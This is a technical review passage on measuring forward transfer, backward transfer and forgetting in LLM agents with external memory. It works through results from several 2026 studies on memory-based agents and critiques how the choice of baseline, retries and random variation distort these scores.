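The three insight designs all show the agent about three pieces of advice at a time, so any difference between them should come from how the agent organises and searches its memory. The comparison is still not perfectly controlled, because what an agent retrieves changes how it acts and therefore what it stores. As a result, the designs also end the stream with different memory contents.

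These are the scores on family B. The last column, calculated here from Hu and colleagues' figures, is the final score minus the memory-free score.

| Test on family B | Learned only B | Learned A, then B | FWT | Final score minus memory-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, raw trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 | +17.0 |
| ALFWorld, bundled insights | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 | +18.0 |
| ALFWorld, separate insights | 55.0 | 53.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
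| ALFWorld, re-queried insights | 79.5 | 78.0 | −1.5 | +24.0 |
| BabyAI, raw trajectories | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 | −3.0 |
| BabyAI, bundled insights | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 | +6.0 |
| BabyAI, separate insights | 32.0 | 47.0 | +15.0 | −2.0 |
| BabyAI, re-queried insights | 48.0 | 45.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

Hu and colleagues base their main conclusion on the results for raw trajectories and bundled insights. In both environments, experience on A lowered the final score on B when the agent stored raw trajectories and raised it when the agent stored insights. When the agent learned only from B, however, raw trajectories scored higher than insights, by 15 points in ALFWorld and 7.5 in BabyAI. Testing only within one family would therefore have favored the format that transfers worse.

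Two of their ALFWorld examples show how a trajectory can mislead. In one, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and it retrieved a successful trajectory from a task that involved placing a bowl but didn't require washing it. It found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that a bowl on a clean surface was probably clean, put it straight in the fridge and failed. An agent that had learned only from family B washed the bowl first, as did the agent with insights. In the other example, the agent had to clean a cloth. It took a hand towel to the sink, looked for soap, put the towel in the basin and picked it up again, but never issued the clean command. The agent with insights succeeded after retrieving the advice that this command works only at a cleaning station.

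More practice on B did not fix the problem. Soon after the switch, the success rate during learning fell below that of the agent that learned only from B, and it stayed lower for the rest of the 200 instances.

In the opposite order, with the agent learning B first and then A, the choice of format mattered much less:

| Test on family A | Learned only A | Learned B, then A | FWT | Final score minus memory-free |
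|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, raw trajectories | 92.0 | 91.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| ALFWorld, bundled insights | 97.0 | 94.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| ALFWorld, separate insights | 96.5 | 97.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| ALFWorld, re-queried insights | 99.0 | 98.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| BabyAI, raw trajectories | 64.0 | 71.0 | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| BabyAI, bundled insights | 65.5 | 73.0 | +7.5 | +3.0 |
| BabyAI, separate insights | 75.5 | 74.5 | −1.0 | +4.5 |
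| BabyAI, re-queried insights | 70.0 | 77.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a procedure from the harder family still works on the easier one. For example, an agent that washes a mug before putting it on the desk takes an unnecessary step but still completes the task. The ALFWorld results provide little evidence either way, because the agent without memory already solves 95 of the 100 instances.

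### Pollution, competition and dilution

Hu and colleagues name three ways in which old and new experience can interfere even though the agent overwrites nothing.

Retrieval pollution happens when the search returns an irrelevant memory and the agent acts on it. For example, a search that counts shared words will match "put a bowl in the fridge" with "put a clean bowl in the fridge" because they share nearly all their words, even though only the second task requires the bowl to be clean.

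Context competition occurs when stored trajectories compete for space in the prompt. If an agent retrieves only one trajectory per task and picks one from family A, a good one from family B goes unused even though it is in the store.

Memory dilution happens because the store grows. An agent will probably retrieve the useful entry from a store of 20, but that entry may rank fiftieth in a store of 2,000 where many entries are similar.

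In practice these three overlap. When the agent with raw trajectories retrieves the wrong bowl record, that record pollutes the prompt and takes the place of a better one. This can happen only because the store holds both families. The experiment does not separate the three problems, but an experimenter could try to, starting from a snapshot taken after both phases. If letting the agent retrieve three trajectories instead of one restored the score, competition for space was probably the main problem. If the score recovered only after the experimenter deleted family A's records, the wrong records were doing harm even with better ones in the prompt.

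Hu and colleagues also looked at which instances the interference affected. They split each test into the instances that the memory-free agent solves and those it fails, and measured the change separately on each part. For ALFWorld family B the parts have 54 and 46 instances, and forward transfer is their weighted average. With raw trajectories, the change was +4.6 points on the instances the memory-free agent solves and −26.1 on the ones it fails:

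$$0.54 \times 4.6 + 0.46 \times (-26.1) = -9.5$$

They conclude that most of the harm from negative transfer occurs on hard instances, where the agent depends most on what it retrieves. This is true of raw trajectories in both environments, but the other negative results on family B showed the opposite pattern. For example, with separate insights in ALFWorld, the agent lost 4.6 points on the instances that the memory-free agent solves and gained 0.9 points on the rest.

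The term "damage" also needs care here. The memory-free agent by definition solves none of the 46 hard instances, so no memory could make it do worse on them. The agent with raw trajectories from both families scored 71, so it must have solved at least 17 of the hard instances even if it solved all 54 easy ones. The −26.1 is its loss relative to an agent that learned only from B, but it still scored at least 37 points higher on the hard instances than the memory-free agent.

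### The same results against two baselines

The two baselines are linked by simple addition. An agent's final gain over the memory-free agent is what family B's own stream would have taught it, plus the forward transfer from A:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to A \to B) - b_B}_{\text{final gain}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to B) - b_B}_{\text{gain from B alone}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{FWT}(A \to B)}_{\text{effect of A}}$$

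In ALFWorld, the two formats that Hu and colleagues contrast produce almost the same final gain. With raw trajectories, the agent gains 26.5 points from B alone but then loses 9.5 from A, for a final gain of 17.0. With bundled insights, it gains 11.5 points from B alone and another 6.5 from A, for a final gain of 18.0. Forward transfer is therefore negative for raw trajectories and positive for bundled insights, even though both formats raise the success rate from 54 percent to a little over 70.

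Ranking the designs by forward transfer would also lead to a poor choice. Re-queried insights have a slightly negative score, −1.5, but the highest final success rate of the four, 78.0. Their score is low because the agent had already learned most of what it needed from family B's own stream, leaving little for family A to add.

The most extreme case is BabyAI with separate insights, where forward transfer to family B is +15.0, the highest in the study. The final score is 47.0, compared with 49 for the memory-free agent. After 400 instances of experience, the agent does no better than the memory-free one and possibly slightly worse, although a two-point gap on 100 instances could easily be chance.

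The +15.0 is large because the baseline is low. An agent that learned only from B with separate insights scored 32.0, which Hu and colleagues report as a loss of 17 points against the memory-free agent. They trace the loss to what they call retrieval diversity collapse, in which the agent kept reading nearly the same advice whatever the situation. The instructions in family B are all variations on "find an object", and the advice the agent writes down is repetitive too. The labels on the entries looked varied, but in one analysis 88.5 percent of the queries returned the same top entry, and 240 retrievals produced only 13 different items. A retrieval log elsewhere in the paper gives a lower figure, 82 of 200 queries, but also shows heavy repetition.

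Experience on family A then added more varied advice about doors, navigation and keeping track of locations. Hu and colleagues think this let the search match each query to more relevant advice. They may be right, but the new entries may instead have helped mainly by pushing some of the repetitive advice out of the prompt, and forward transfer alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, most of the measured transfer consists of undoing harm that the memory design had caused.

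Across the four designs on BabyAI family B, the lower an agent's within-task score (its score after learning only from B), the higher its measured forward transfer from A. The within-task scores span 21.5 points and the final scores only 9.5, so the differences in forward transfer come mostly from the baseline. Chance also contributes to this pattern, because a baseline that is low by bad luck raises the transfer score.

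Hu and colleagues warn about this with a milder example. On BabyAI family A, re-queried insights have a forward transfer of +7.5 and separate insights −1.0, but the final scores are only 3 points apart, at 77.5 and 74.5. Hu and colleagues defend the metric as a measure of how much each design gains from the other family's experience, which is fair as long as nobody uses it to rank the agents.

### High transfer and heavy forgetting in one run

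Hu and colleagues also measured backward transfer, by retesting the first family after the agent had learned the second:

| Memory design | ALFWorld, A after learning B | ALFWorld, B after learning A | BabyAI, A after learning B | BabyAI, B after learning A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | +0.5 | −5.5 | +3.0 | −4.0 |
| Bundled insights | −1.0 | −3.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Separate insights | +1.5 | +0.5 | −10.0 | +4.0 |
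| Re-queried insights | −0.5 | −5.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper gives the +3.5 for bundled insights as +3.0 in another table.)

The −10.0 and the +15.0 come from the same BabyAI run. The design that seemed to benefit most from old experience when learning a new family also lost the most on the old one. Hu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity, as in neural networks, but caused by memory dilution instead of overwritten weights. After the second phase, the store was full of similar advice about searching a grid. When the agent went back to picking up objects and opening doors, the entries from the first phase were still in the store, but it often retrieved the search advice instead.

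The explanation is plausible, but the size of the store seems to be only part of it. Each phase had 200 instances and each instance produced about three insights, so the search advice should make up only around half of the entries. To crowd out the rest, it must also match the old queries well, perhaps because its labels are so general. One label applies whenever the target object is missing from the first few observations, which is probably true of many tasks. Hu and colleagues support the explanation with examples of the stored entries, but they don't report deleting the search advice and testing again, which would have settled the question.

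High forward transfer did not always come with forgetting. In the same environment and order, bundled insights had forward transfer of +9.0 and no measured forgetting (0.0), probably because one entry per attempt keeps the store smaller and each bundle contains a mixture of advice. With two runs per condition and one pair of families per environment, the experiment shows that the trade-off can occur in a memory-based agent, but not how often. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their set-up is exhaustive.

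The separate insights look worse still when compared with the memory-free baseline. After learning only family A, the agent scored 75.5 on it, compared with 70 without memory. It then lost ten points on A, ending the run at 65.5. It also finished below the memory-free agent on B, at 47 compared with 49, even though it had the best forward transfer in the study.

### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

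| What the experimenter wants to know | Score to start from | Score to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Does experience elsewhere help with a family the agent has never practised? | After the earlier families only | Memory-free agent |
| Does earlier experience help or hinder an agent that is also going to practise the new family? | After the earlier families and the new one | Agent that learned only from the new family |
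| How much better is the agent now than the same model without memory? | Current memory state | Memory-free agent |

The within-task baseline suits someone designing a memory system and deciding whether to keep one store for everything or a separate store for each kind of work. In ALFWorld, an agent that stores raw trajectories would score 80.5 on family B with a separate store, against 71.0 with a shared one. A comparison with the memory-free agent would not have shown this difference.

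The memory-free agent is the better baseline for judging what a deployed agent can do. With a forward transfer of −9.5, the agent still solves 71 percent of the instances, compared with 54 percent without its memory, so the negative score would be falsely reassuring if the agent shouldn't be good at that family. The 2017 version matters when nobody intends the agent to practise the family, since it measures what the agent picks up from other work.

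An experimenter can avoid choosing a single baseline by publishing four scores on the same held-out test of family B: with no memory, after A only, after B only, and after A then B. Every version of forward transfer from A to B can then be calculated by subtraction. Hu and colleagues report all of these scores except the one after A only, so their results don't show whether learning to put a mug on a desk improves an agent's first attempt at putting a clean mug there.

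## Backward transfer and forgetting over a changing memory

Forward transfer measures how old experience affects performance on a new task family. New experience can also affect performance on old families. For example, after a month of heating food, a household agent may have become worse or better at cleaning mugs. Backward transfer measures this change relative to the agent's score just after it learned the old family. Forgetting measures it relative to the best score the agent ever reached on that family, and the two numbers can differ a lot for the same run.

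### Measuring the fall from the peak

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced the forgetting measure for image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence. In the notation of the performance matrix, these are forgetting on task j after the learner has finished task k, and the average over all earlier tasks:

$$f_k(j) = \max_{j \le l < k} R(l,j) - R(k,j), \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_k(j)$$

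In the invented three-task matrix from the first section, task 1 went from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.60. Its best earlier score was 0.75, so its forgetting is 0.15. Task 2 went from 0.60 to 0.65, so its forgetting is −0.05. Average forgetting is 0.05, whereas BWT for the same matrix is −0.025. The measured loss is twice as large under forgetting because it includes the 0.05 that task 1 gained from task 2 and then lost.

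A learner that never changes forgets nothing, so low forgetting means little by itself. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure the inability to learn, which they call intransigence. They take a reference model trained on all the data so far and subtract the learner's score from the reference model's score on the task the learner has just finished. An agent that stopped writing to memory on its first day would have perfect forgetting scores but probably high intransigence.

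The forgetting measure also ignores how good the agent was to begin with. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports a test in which a coding agent, OpenCode, had full control over its own notes while it worked through a stream of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Memory-free | Peak | After 400 steps | Forgetting | Final gain over memory-free |
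|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 | 10 | +8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 | 22 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by about the same amount from their peaks, but GPT-5.5 ended up worse than it would have been with no memory, while Sonnet 5 kept almost half of its gain.

### Retesting an instance after more updates

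The performance matrix needs task families that begin and end. Dong and colleagues avoid this in SeqMem-Eval, their evaluation framework, by treating every instance as its own task and counting time in memory updates. Let x(τ) be the instance at step τ and M(τ) the memory state when the agent first meets it. Acc is 1 if the agent solves the instance with a given memory state and 0 if it fails. Backward transfer over a horizon of t updates is then:

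$$\mathrm{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t}) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)\right]$$

Dong and colleagues call BWT(1) immediate validity. It measures whether an agent does better on a problem right after attempting it, receiving feedback and updating its memory.

The baseline here is the agent's score before it has stored anything about the instance, whereas the 2017 formula starts from the score after the learner has studied the task. (One sentence in the paper describes M(τ) as the memory after instance τ, but the update rule and the meaning of BWT(1) both require it to be the memory before τ.) BWT(t) therefore combines what the agent learned from the instance with the effect of later updates on that learning. Subtracting BWT(1) from BWT(t) roughly isolates the effect of the later updates, giving a measure closer to classical backward transfer.

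Suppose an agent fails an instance, solves it one update later, and fails it again after 50 updates. The instance adds +1 to the sum for BWT(1) and 0 to the sum for BWT(50), although the agent has plainly lost something. The forgetting measure in SeqMem-Eval registers the loss:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\max_{\tau \le \tau' \le \tau+t}\mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau'}) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t})\right]$$

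The maximum in this formula includes the current score, so no instance can contribute less than zero. An improvement on one instance therefore can't offset a loss on another, unlike in the 2018 version. Applying this rule to the three-task matrix would raise forgetting from 0.05 to 0.075.

Calculating F(t) exactly would mean testing every instance after every update. For a stream of 500 problems and a horizon of 100 updates, that is 400 instances under 101 memory states each, or 40,400 tests. Dong and colleagues instead reuse the tests they already ran for backward transfer at a few chosen horizons, and replace the true maximum with the best score at any of those horizons up to t. With four horizons, this takes 1,600 tests. The approximation misses any success gained and lost between two checkpoints, which can lower F(t), although random variation pushes it up.

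### Eight memory methods on six streams

Dong and colleagues ran SeqMem-Eval with two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7. The six streams are HumanEval, APIBench, ALFWorld, competition mathematics (MATH500), and multiple-choice questions on engineering and on physics (both from MMLU-Pro). They tested these memory methods, of which only the last four ran on ALFWorld:

- ExpRecent adds the last 3 or the last 10 tasks to the prompt; the two settings count as separate methods.
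- ExpRAG retrieves the three most similar past tasks.
- DC-RS, a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the LLM rewrite a cheat sheet from similar past cases before each answer.
- Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows from successful attempts.
- G-Memory links past tasks and insights in a graph.
- ExpeL-ST and ExpeL-MT both store successful attempts and general insights. ExpeL-ST gets a single try at each problem and ExpeL-MT up to three.

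With Qwen3-8B, backward transfer was often positive over short horizons, but it didn't keep growing as the agent gained experience. BWT(1) was often below 5 percent and sometimes negative. Dong and colleagues find this surprising because the agent has just received feedback on the problem it retakes. They conclude that many memory updates are shallow.

A simpler part of the explanation is that, in their versions of Agent Workflow Memory and ExpeL-ST, the agent writes to memory only after a success. A failed instance leaves the memory unchanged, so the retest is another try under the same conditions. A solved instance scores 1, so its score can only stay the same or fall. For these two methods, BWT(1) can therefore hardly be positive except by chance. A low value is still informative for a method that records its failures, although even then the score can rise only on instances the agent failed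 the first time.

Forgetting generally grew with the horizon. ExpRecent, which keeps only the last three or ten tasks, could show negative backward transfer once an instance had left that window. Discarding old tasks explains the forgetting, but not why scores fell below the first attempt. The engineering stream, at least, groups questions by subject, so the window probably held related questions at the first attempt and unrelated ones at the retest. ExpRAG can still retrieve old tasks, and its backward transfer mostly stayed near zero. G-Memory's backward transfer was sometimes higher, but it rose and fell with no clear trend.

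All of these retests use instances the agent has already attempted, so they partly measure whether it can find its own record of the attempt, which makes them an easier test than held-out problems.

### Large gains in the stream, small gains outside it

SeqMem-Eval reports online accuracy and held-out accuracy. Online accuracy is the share of instances the agent solves as it works through the stream. Held-out accuracy, H(τ), is its score on a fixed held-out test with the memory state at step τ. The table shows the gain over the memory-free agent, in percentage points, for the two versions of ExpeL with Qwen3-8B. The held-out gains use the final memory state.

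| Stream | Held-out problems | ExpeL-ST, online | ExpeL-ST, held out | ExpeL-MT, online | ExpeL-MT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 32 | +4.6 | +3.1 | +9.1 | 0.0 |
| MATH500 | 280 | +4.8 | +2.5 | +11.6 | 0.0 |
| APIBench | 120 | +6.1 | −1.1 | +17.5 | +5.5 |
| Engineering | 96 | +3.3 | +8.3 | +16.9 | +4.2 |
| Physics | 129 | +2.2 | −3.1 | +14.1 | +3.1 |
| ALFWorld | 24 | +6.4 | −16.7 | +26.4 | −12.5 |

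ExpeL-MT had the highest online accuracy on every stream. On MATH500 it raised the online score from 68.6 to 80.2, but on held-out problems it scored 67.5, the same as the agent without memory. On ALFWorld it scored 79.3 online, against 52.9 for the agent without memory, but 62.5 against 75.0 on the held-out test. That test had only 24 instances, so the gap is 15 solved against 18, which is weak evidence that the memory did harm. Over the six streams, the average gain was 15.9 points online and almost exactly zero held out.

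The retries can explain most of this. During the stream, ExpeL-MT gets up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, an evaluator with access to the correct answer tells the agent whether it succeeded, and the agent writes a reflection on any failure before trying again. On the held-out test it gets only one attempt. With three independent attempts at each ALFWorld instance, the memory-free agent would solve 1 − (1 − 0.529)³, or 90 percent, of the instances. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that fails an instance once is likely to fail it again, so the real figure would be lower. But retries alone could still account for a score of 79.3. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, an agent that guesses at random without repeating a wrong answer has a 30 percent chance of success in three attempts, compared with 10 percent in one.

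The single-try version gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. With only one attempt, ExpeL-MT loses 20.0 of its 26.4 extra points on ALFWorld and 6.8 of its 11.6 on MATH500. The comparison is imperfect because retries also change what the agent stores. ExpeL-MT draws lessons from pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same problem. A cleaner control would give the memory-free agent three attempts with the same feedback.

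Memory also requires a lot of computation. With Qwen3-8B, ExpRecent and ExpRAG used about 4.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that an LLM reads and writes) as the memory-free agent, ExpeL-MT 7.4 times, G-Memory about 13 times and DC-RS about 36 times. DC-RS performed much like methods that used a fraction as many tokens. A memory-free agent with any of these token budgets could attempt each problem several times.

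SeqMem-Eval measures the change in held-out accuracy by fitting a straight line to H(τ) over the stream and reporting its slope, with the length of the stream set to 1. The slope can be positive even when the agent finishes below a memory-free agent, and negative when it finishes above. On ALFWorld, ExpeL-MT has a slope of +0.220, so the fitted line rises by 22 points, yet the agent finishes below the memory-free one. Its earlier memory states were probably worse still. On engineering, the slope is −0.095, but the agent finishes 4.2 points above the memory-free one.

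When Dong and colleagues took memory built on MATH500 and tested it on physics questions, accuracy stayed below the memory-free score throughout, even where the memory had seemed to help with math.

### A dip that most methods share

SeqMem-Eval also includes measures of how online accuracy develops. They all use the cumulative average Ā(τ), the share of instances solved up to step τ. Peak-to-end drop (PED) is meant to show an agent getting worse, and minimum-to-end recovery (MER) an agent getting better:

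$$\mathrm{PED} = \max_\tau \bar{A}(\tau) - \bar{A}(T), \qquad \mathrm{MER} = \bar{A}(T) - \min_\tau \bar{A}(\tau)$$

A third number, r_min, gives the position of the lowest point as a fraction of the stream.

A cumulative average is sensitive to the first few instances. With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, Agent Workflow Memory has a PED of 0.486, which Dong and colleagues describe as severe degradation without recovery. Its final online accuracy was 51.4 percent, so its peak was 100 percent. A cumulative average can be 100 percent only if the agent has solved every instance so far, so the peak reflects an unbroken run of successes at the start of the stream. The agent finished 1.5 points below the memory-free one, which does not suggest severe degradation.

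These measures also assume that the instances are about equally difficult throughout, which may not hold for APIBench. With Qwen3-8B, five of the eight methods have their lowest point at 0.50, halfway through the 911 instances. With MiniMax-M2.7, seven of the eight do. The most likely cause is a run of hard instances just before the middle, since all the methods processed the instances in the same order.

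ExpRecent with a window of three makes it hard to believe that the memories themselves were at their worst halfway and then recovered. Its memory contains three tasks halfway through the stream, just as it does near the beginning and at the end, so it can't build up damage or repair it. It still reaches its low at 0.50 with both models. With Qwen3-8B its MER is 0.034, which means that its average accuracy over the whole stream was 3.4 points above its average for the first half, so its accuracy was about 7 points higher in the second half than in the first. The interpretation guide in SeqMem-Eval labels a low point in the middle followed by a rise as "delayed recovery", which would attribute to the memory a change that most likely came from the questions.

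Comparison with the memory-free agent's curve over the same instances would settle this. If that curve dips in the same place, subtracting it from the other curves leaves the part that memory could explain.

### Before and after a new subject

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, used a design closer to the classical one. They let an agent learn some task families, moved it to a new one, and retested it on held-out problems from the old ones. They did this for four parts of an agent that can change with experience: notes, skills, workflow and model weights. For each part, they compared ordinary updating with Capability-Preserving Evolution, their version of updating that protects older material.

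The experiment on notes used a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory with GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent first learned from 30 problems each in counting and probability, prealgebra, and number theory, and then from 30 geometry problems. On 200 held-out problems from each of the first three subjects, average accuracy across the two models fell from 83.9 percent before the geometry problems to 81.6 percent after them. In a protected version, notes that the agent had repeatedly checked and found useful were harder to delete or rewrite, and the average fell only to 83.3 percent.

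In the terms used here, backward transfer was −2.3 points without protection and −0.6 with it. The direction is plausible, but 2.3 points is only four or five problems in 200, and Yu and colleagues ran the experiment with one random seed. The benefit also varied by subject. With GPT-4o mini, protection added 3.5 points on counting and probability and nothing on prealgebra.

The much larger figure in the abstract comes from the experiment on workflows, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrote an agent's procedure for customer-service tasks after failures on complex cases. With GPT-5.1, the agent then scored 41.8 percent on simple tasks with ordinary updating and 52.8 percent with protection. Both scores were measured after the rewriting, so the 11-point difference is the benefit of protection. By itself, it doesn't show that the agent lost anything, because the original workflow could also have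 scored 41.8 percent. The sample is also small, with 27 of 68 simple tasks solved with ordinary updating and 35 with protection.

When the LLM rewrote the workflow after failures on complex tasks, it often added validation steps and detours. As these checks built up, they could reject valid but slightly unusual actions and end attempts that the agent could have rescued. The agent did worse on easy tasks because of the added steps, so restoring lost knowledge wouldn't have helped.

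The agent could keep 30 skills and discarded the least used when it ran out of room, so new skills displaced old ones as it moved from algebra to geometry to number theory. GPT-4o mini scored 82.6 percent on algebra at the end, compared with 84.4 percent when the agent merged similar skills to free up space.

Yu and colleagues explain all four cases with one mechanism. Suppose the state of the agent is a point in space and the old tasks are at a local optimum. A small step of size η that improves the new task then raises the loss on the old tasks by approximately

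$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and H measures how sharply the old tasks' loss curves in each direction. The old tasks suffer if the step goes in a direction to which they are sensitive. This works for weights, which can move by tiny amounts. A list of notes has no gradient. Deleting one note can remove an ability completely, and adding one may change nothing for weeks, until a search happens to return it. For notes and skills the derivation is an analogy.

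### Deleted, rewritten or not found

When an agent with a memory store does worse on an old task family, the useful entry may have met one of three fates. The agent deleted it, the agent rewrote it until it no longer helped, or the entry is still there and the search no longer returns it (or returns it among worse ones). The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. But a memory store allows tests that have no simple equivalent for weights. Suppose the experimenter has a snapshot from just after the agent learned the old family, and a log of which entries it retrieved at that time:

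1. Restore the snapshot and repeat the old test. If the score stays low, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in a changed tool or a changed environment.
2. Look for the logged entries in the current store. A missing entry has been deleted or merged into another.
3. Put the current versions of those entries into the prompt by hand. If the score recovers, the search was at fault.
4. Put the original versions into the prompt. If only these restore the score, deletion or rewriting caused the loss.
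5. Remove everything the agent has written since the snapshot and let it search as usual. If the old entries are unchanged and the score recovers, newer entries were getting in the way.

For example, suppose the agent once solved 80 percent of cleaning tasks and now solves 60 percent. It solves 65 percent when given the current entries by hand, and 78 percent when given the original ones. Of the 20 lost points, 5 come from the search, 13 come from deletion or rewriting, and 2 remain unexplained. This matters to anyone worried about what the agent can do, because a better search could recover the 5 points without any new learning, and a saved copy of the original entries could recover nearly all 20.

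Two papers use this kind of subtraction on tests of recall. Let N be the normal score, S the score when the experimenter supplies the relevant items from the store, and O the score when the experimenter supplies the original material. The distance from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

$$1 - N = \underbrace{(S - N)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(O - S)}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{(1 - O)}_{\text{use}}$$

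In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), supplying the right items from a store of raw text passages raised accuracy from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95. The store contained nearly all the information needed, but the system was picking the wrong passages. With notes written by an LLM, supplying the right ones recovered only 0.036 in accuracy, or 6 percent of the total loss. Most of the remaining loss occurred because the information was missing from the notes or unusable.

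Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, found the same contrast over longer periods. Their benchmark, AgingBench, feeds an agent 50 sessions of conversation and questions it at ten checkpoints without letting the questions change its memory. They count how many facts have vanished from the store by the end. Separately, they measure how far accuracy falls on facts that are still in it. These are results for five of their ten memory systems with GPT-4o mini:

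| Memory system | What it keeps | Share of facts gone | Accuracy drop on facts still stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Raw passages | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Summarize | A running summary | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Consolidating | A memory it keeps rewriting | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Naive RAG and A-Mem became much less reliable even though they lost no facts. A user would have trouble noticing, because the agent with raw passages rarely declined to answer and instead gave, more and more often, a similar value that belonged to someone else.

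A stronger model improves only the steps it performs. When the LLM manages the memory itself, replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer gpt-6-luna reduced the share of vanished facts from 0.76 to 0.09. For Naive RAG, where the LLM only reads the search results, the drop in accuracy stayed at 0.37.

Zhu and colleagues also asked for the same facts indirectly, for example by requesting an email to "my gym" instead of asking for the gym's name. Accuracy fell further, and in the systems that search a memory store, much of the extra loss occurred at retrieval. An indirect request gives the search fewer clues. Real tasks often involve such requests, so direct questions probably underestimate how much agents have lost in practice.

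*MemFail* (2026) describes a case in which an agent retrieved a related memory but missed the detail it needed. The agent had learned that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, it retrieved a note that she does so "only during certain visits to places" and answered "maybe". According to the diagnosis in *MemFail*, the store contained enough to recover the hometown condition, but the search didn't return that part.

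Researchers don't always define retrieval failure the same way. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts a failure as a retrieval failure both when the search misses a stored memory and when the stored memories lack the necessary detail. A better search would fix only the first kind, so a high rate of retrieval failure under this definition doesn't show that the knowledge is still stored.

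Facts are also easier to trace than skills. An experimenter can check whether a store contains the name of a gym, but may not know which of 300 notes made an agent good at cleaning tasks. The log of earlier retrievals helps here because the experimenter can use it to replay the context that worked before.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* isolates the effect of rewriting memory by putting the whole memory into the prompt, which removes the need for search. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly with the correct solutions available, updating its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved 52.6 percent. When it instead wrote its notes from the whole set at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten complete runs, average accuracy was 58.5 percent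 without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds.

The agent hadn't moved on to anything new in these tests, so no later task could have interfered. The notes got worse because the LLM kept revising them, merging puzzles that only looked alike and dropping the conditions under which a rule applied. Negative backward transfer in an agent that rewrites its notes may therefore have little to do with the new task family. A useful control would give the agent the same number of updates on the old family alone.

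Dong and colleagues traced what looks like a true deletion from memory. ExpeL-MT can hold 20 general insights, and its engineering stream began with heat and thermodynamics before turning to electrical engineering. They followed one held-out question, about steam condensing in a pipe, through nine checkpoints. The agent answered correctly at four of the first five, when between one and six insights about heat remained, and incorrectly at the last four, when none did. Retrieval doesn't explain the failures, because the agent was still retrieving past problems about steam, and their similarity to the question had risen slightly, from 0.678 to 0.753.

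That fits deletion well, but the evidence is a single question with one sampled answer per checkpoint. The agent also answered it incorrectly when it had six insights about heat, the most at any checkpoint, and correctly when it had only one. A direct test would be to restore the lost insights to the final memory and ask the question several times.

Supplying the right entry won't always fix a failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent consistently solves without memory and fails with it. In 52 percent of these failures, the agent failed because it followed a memory item, most often a wrong one. Adding a correct note leaves the wrong one in the prompt, and the agent may keep following it, so removing entries is the more informative test in these cases.

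## How random variation distorts transfer and forgetting scores

Suppose an agent solves a cleaning task on Monday and fails it on Friday. It may have forgotten something, or its chance of success may have been 60% on both days. Some of the formulas in the previous sections average out this random variation, while others count it as forgetting.

### Different results from the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 GitHub issues, for 60,000 attempts in total. The same agent's lowest and highest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, even though the agents kept nothing from one attempt to the next. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They issued different first commands, and only the second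 run fixed the issue.

Both of those runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, so 0 should make the runs identical, but small numerical differences in the computation remain. Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

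Overall scores are sometimes steadier than this. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models over three complete runs, and the models kept the same ranks. When an LLM judge scored the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points, so scoring itself adds some variation. But an average can stay steady while many individual instances change, because new successes offset new failures. This offsetting doesn't happen in forgetting measures that are computed instance by instance.

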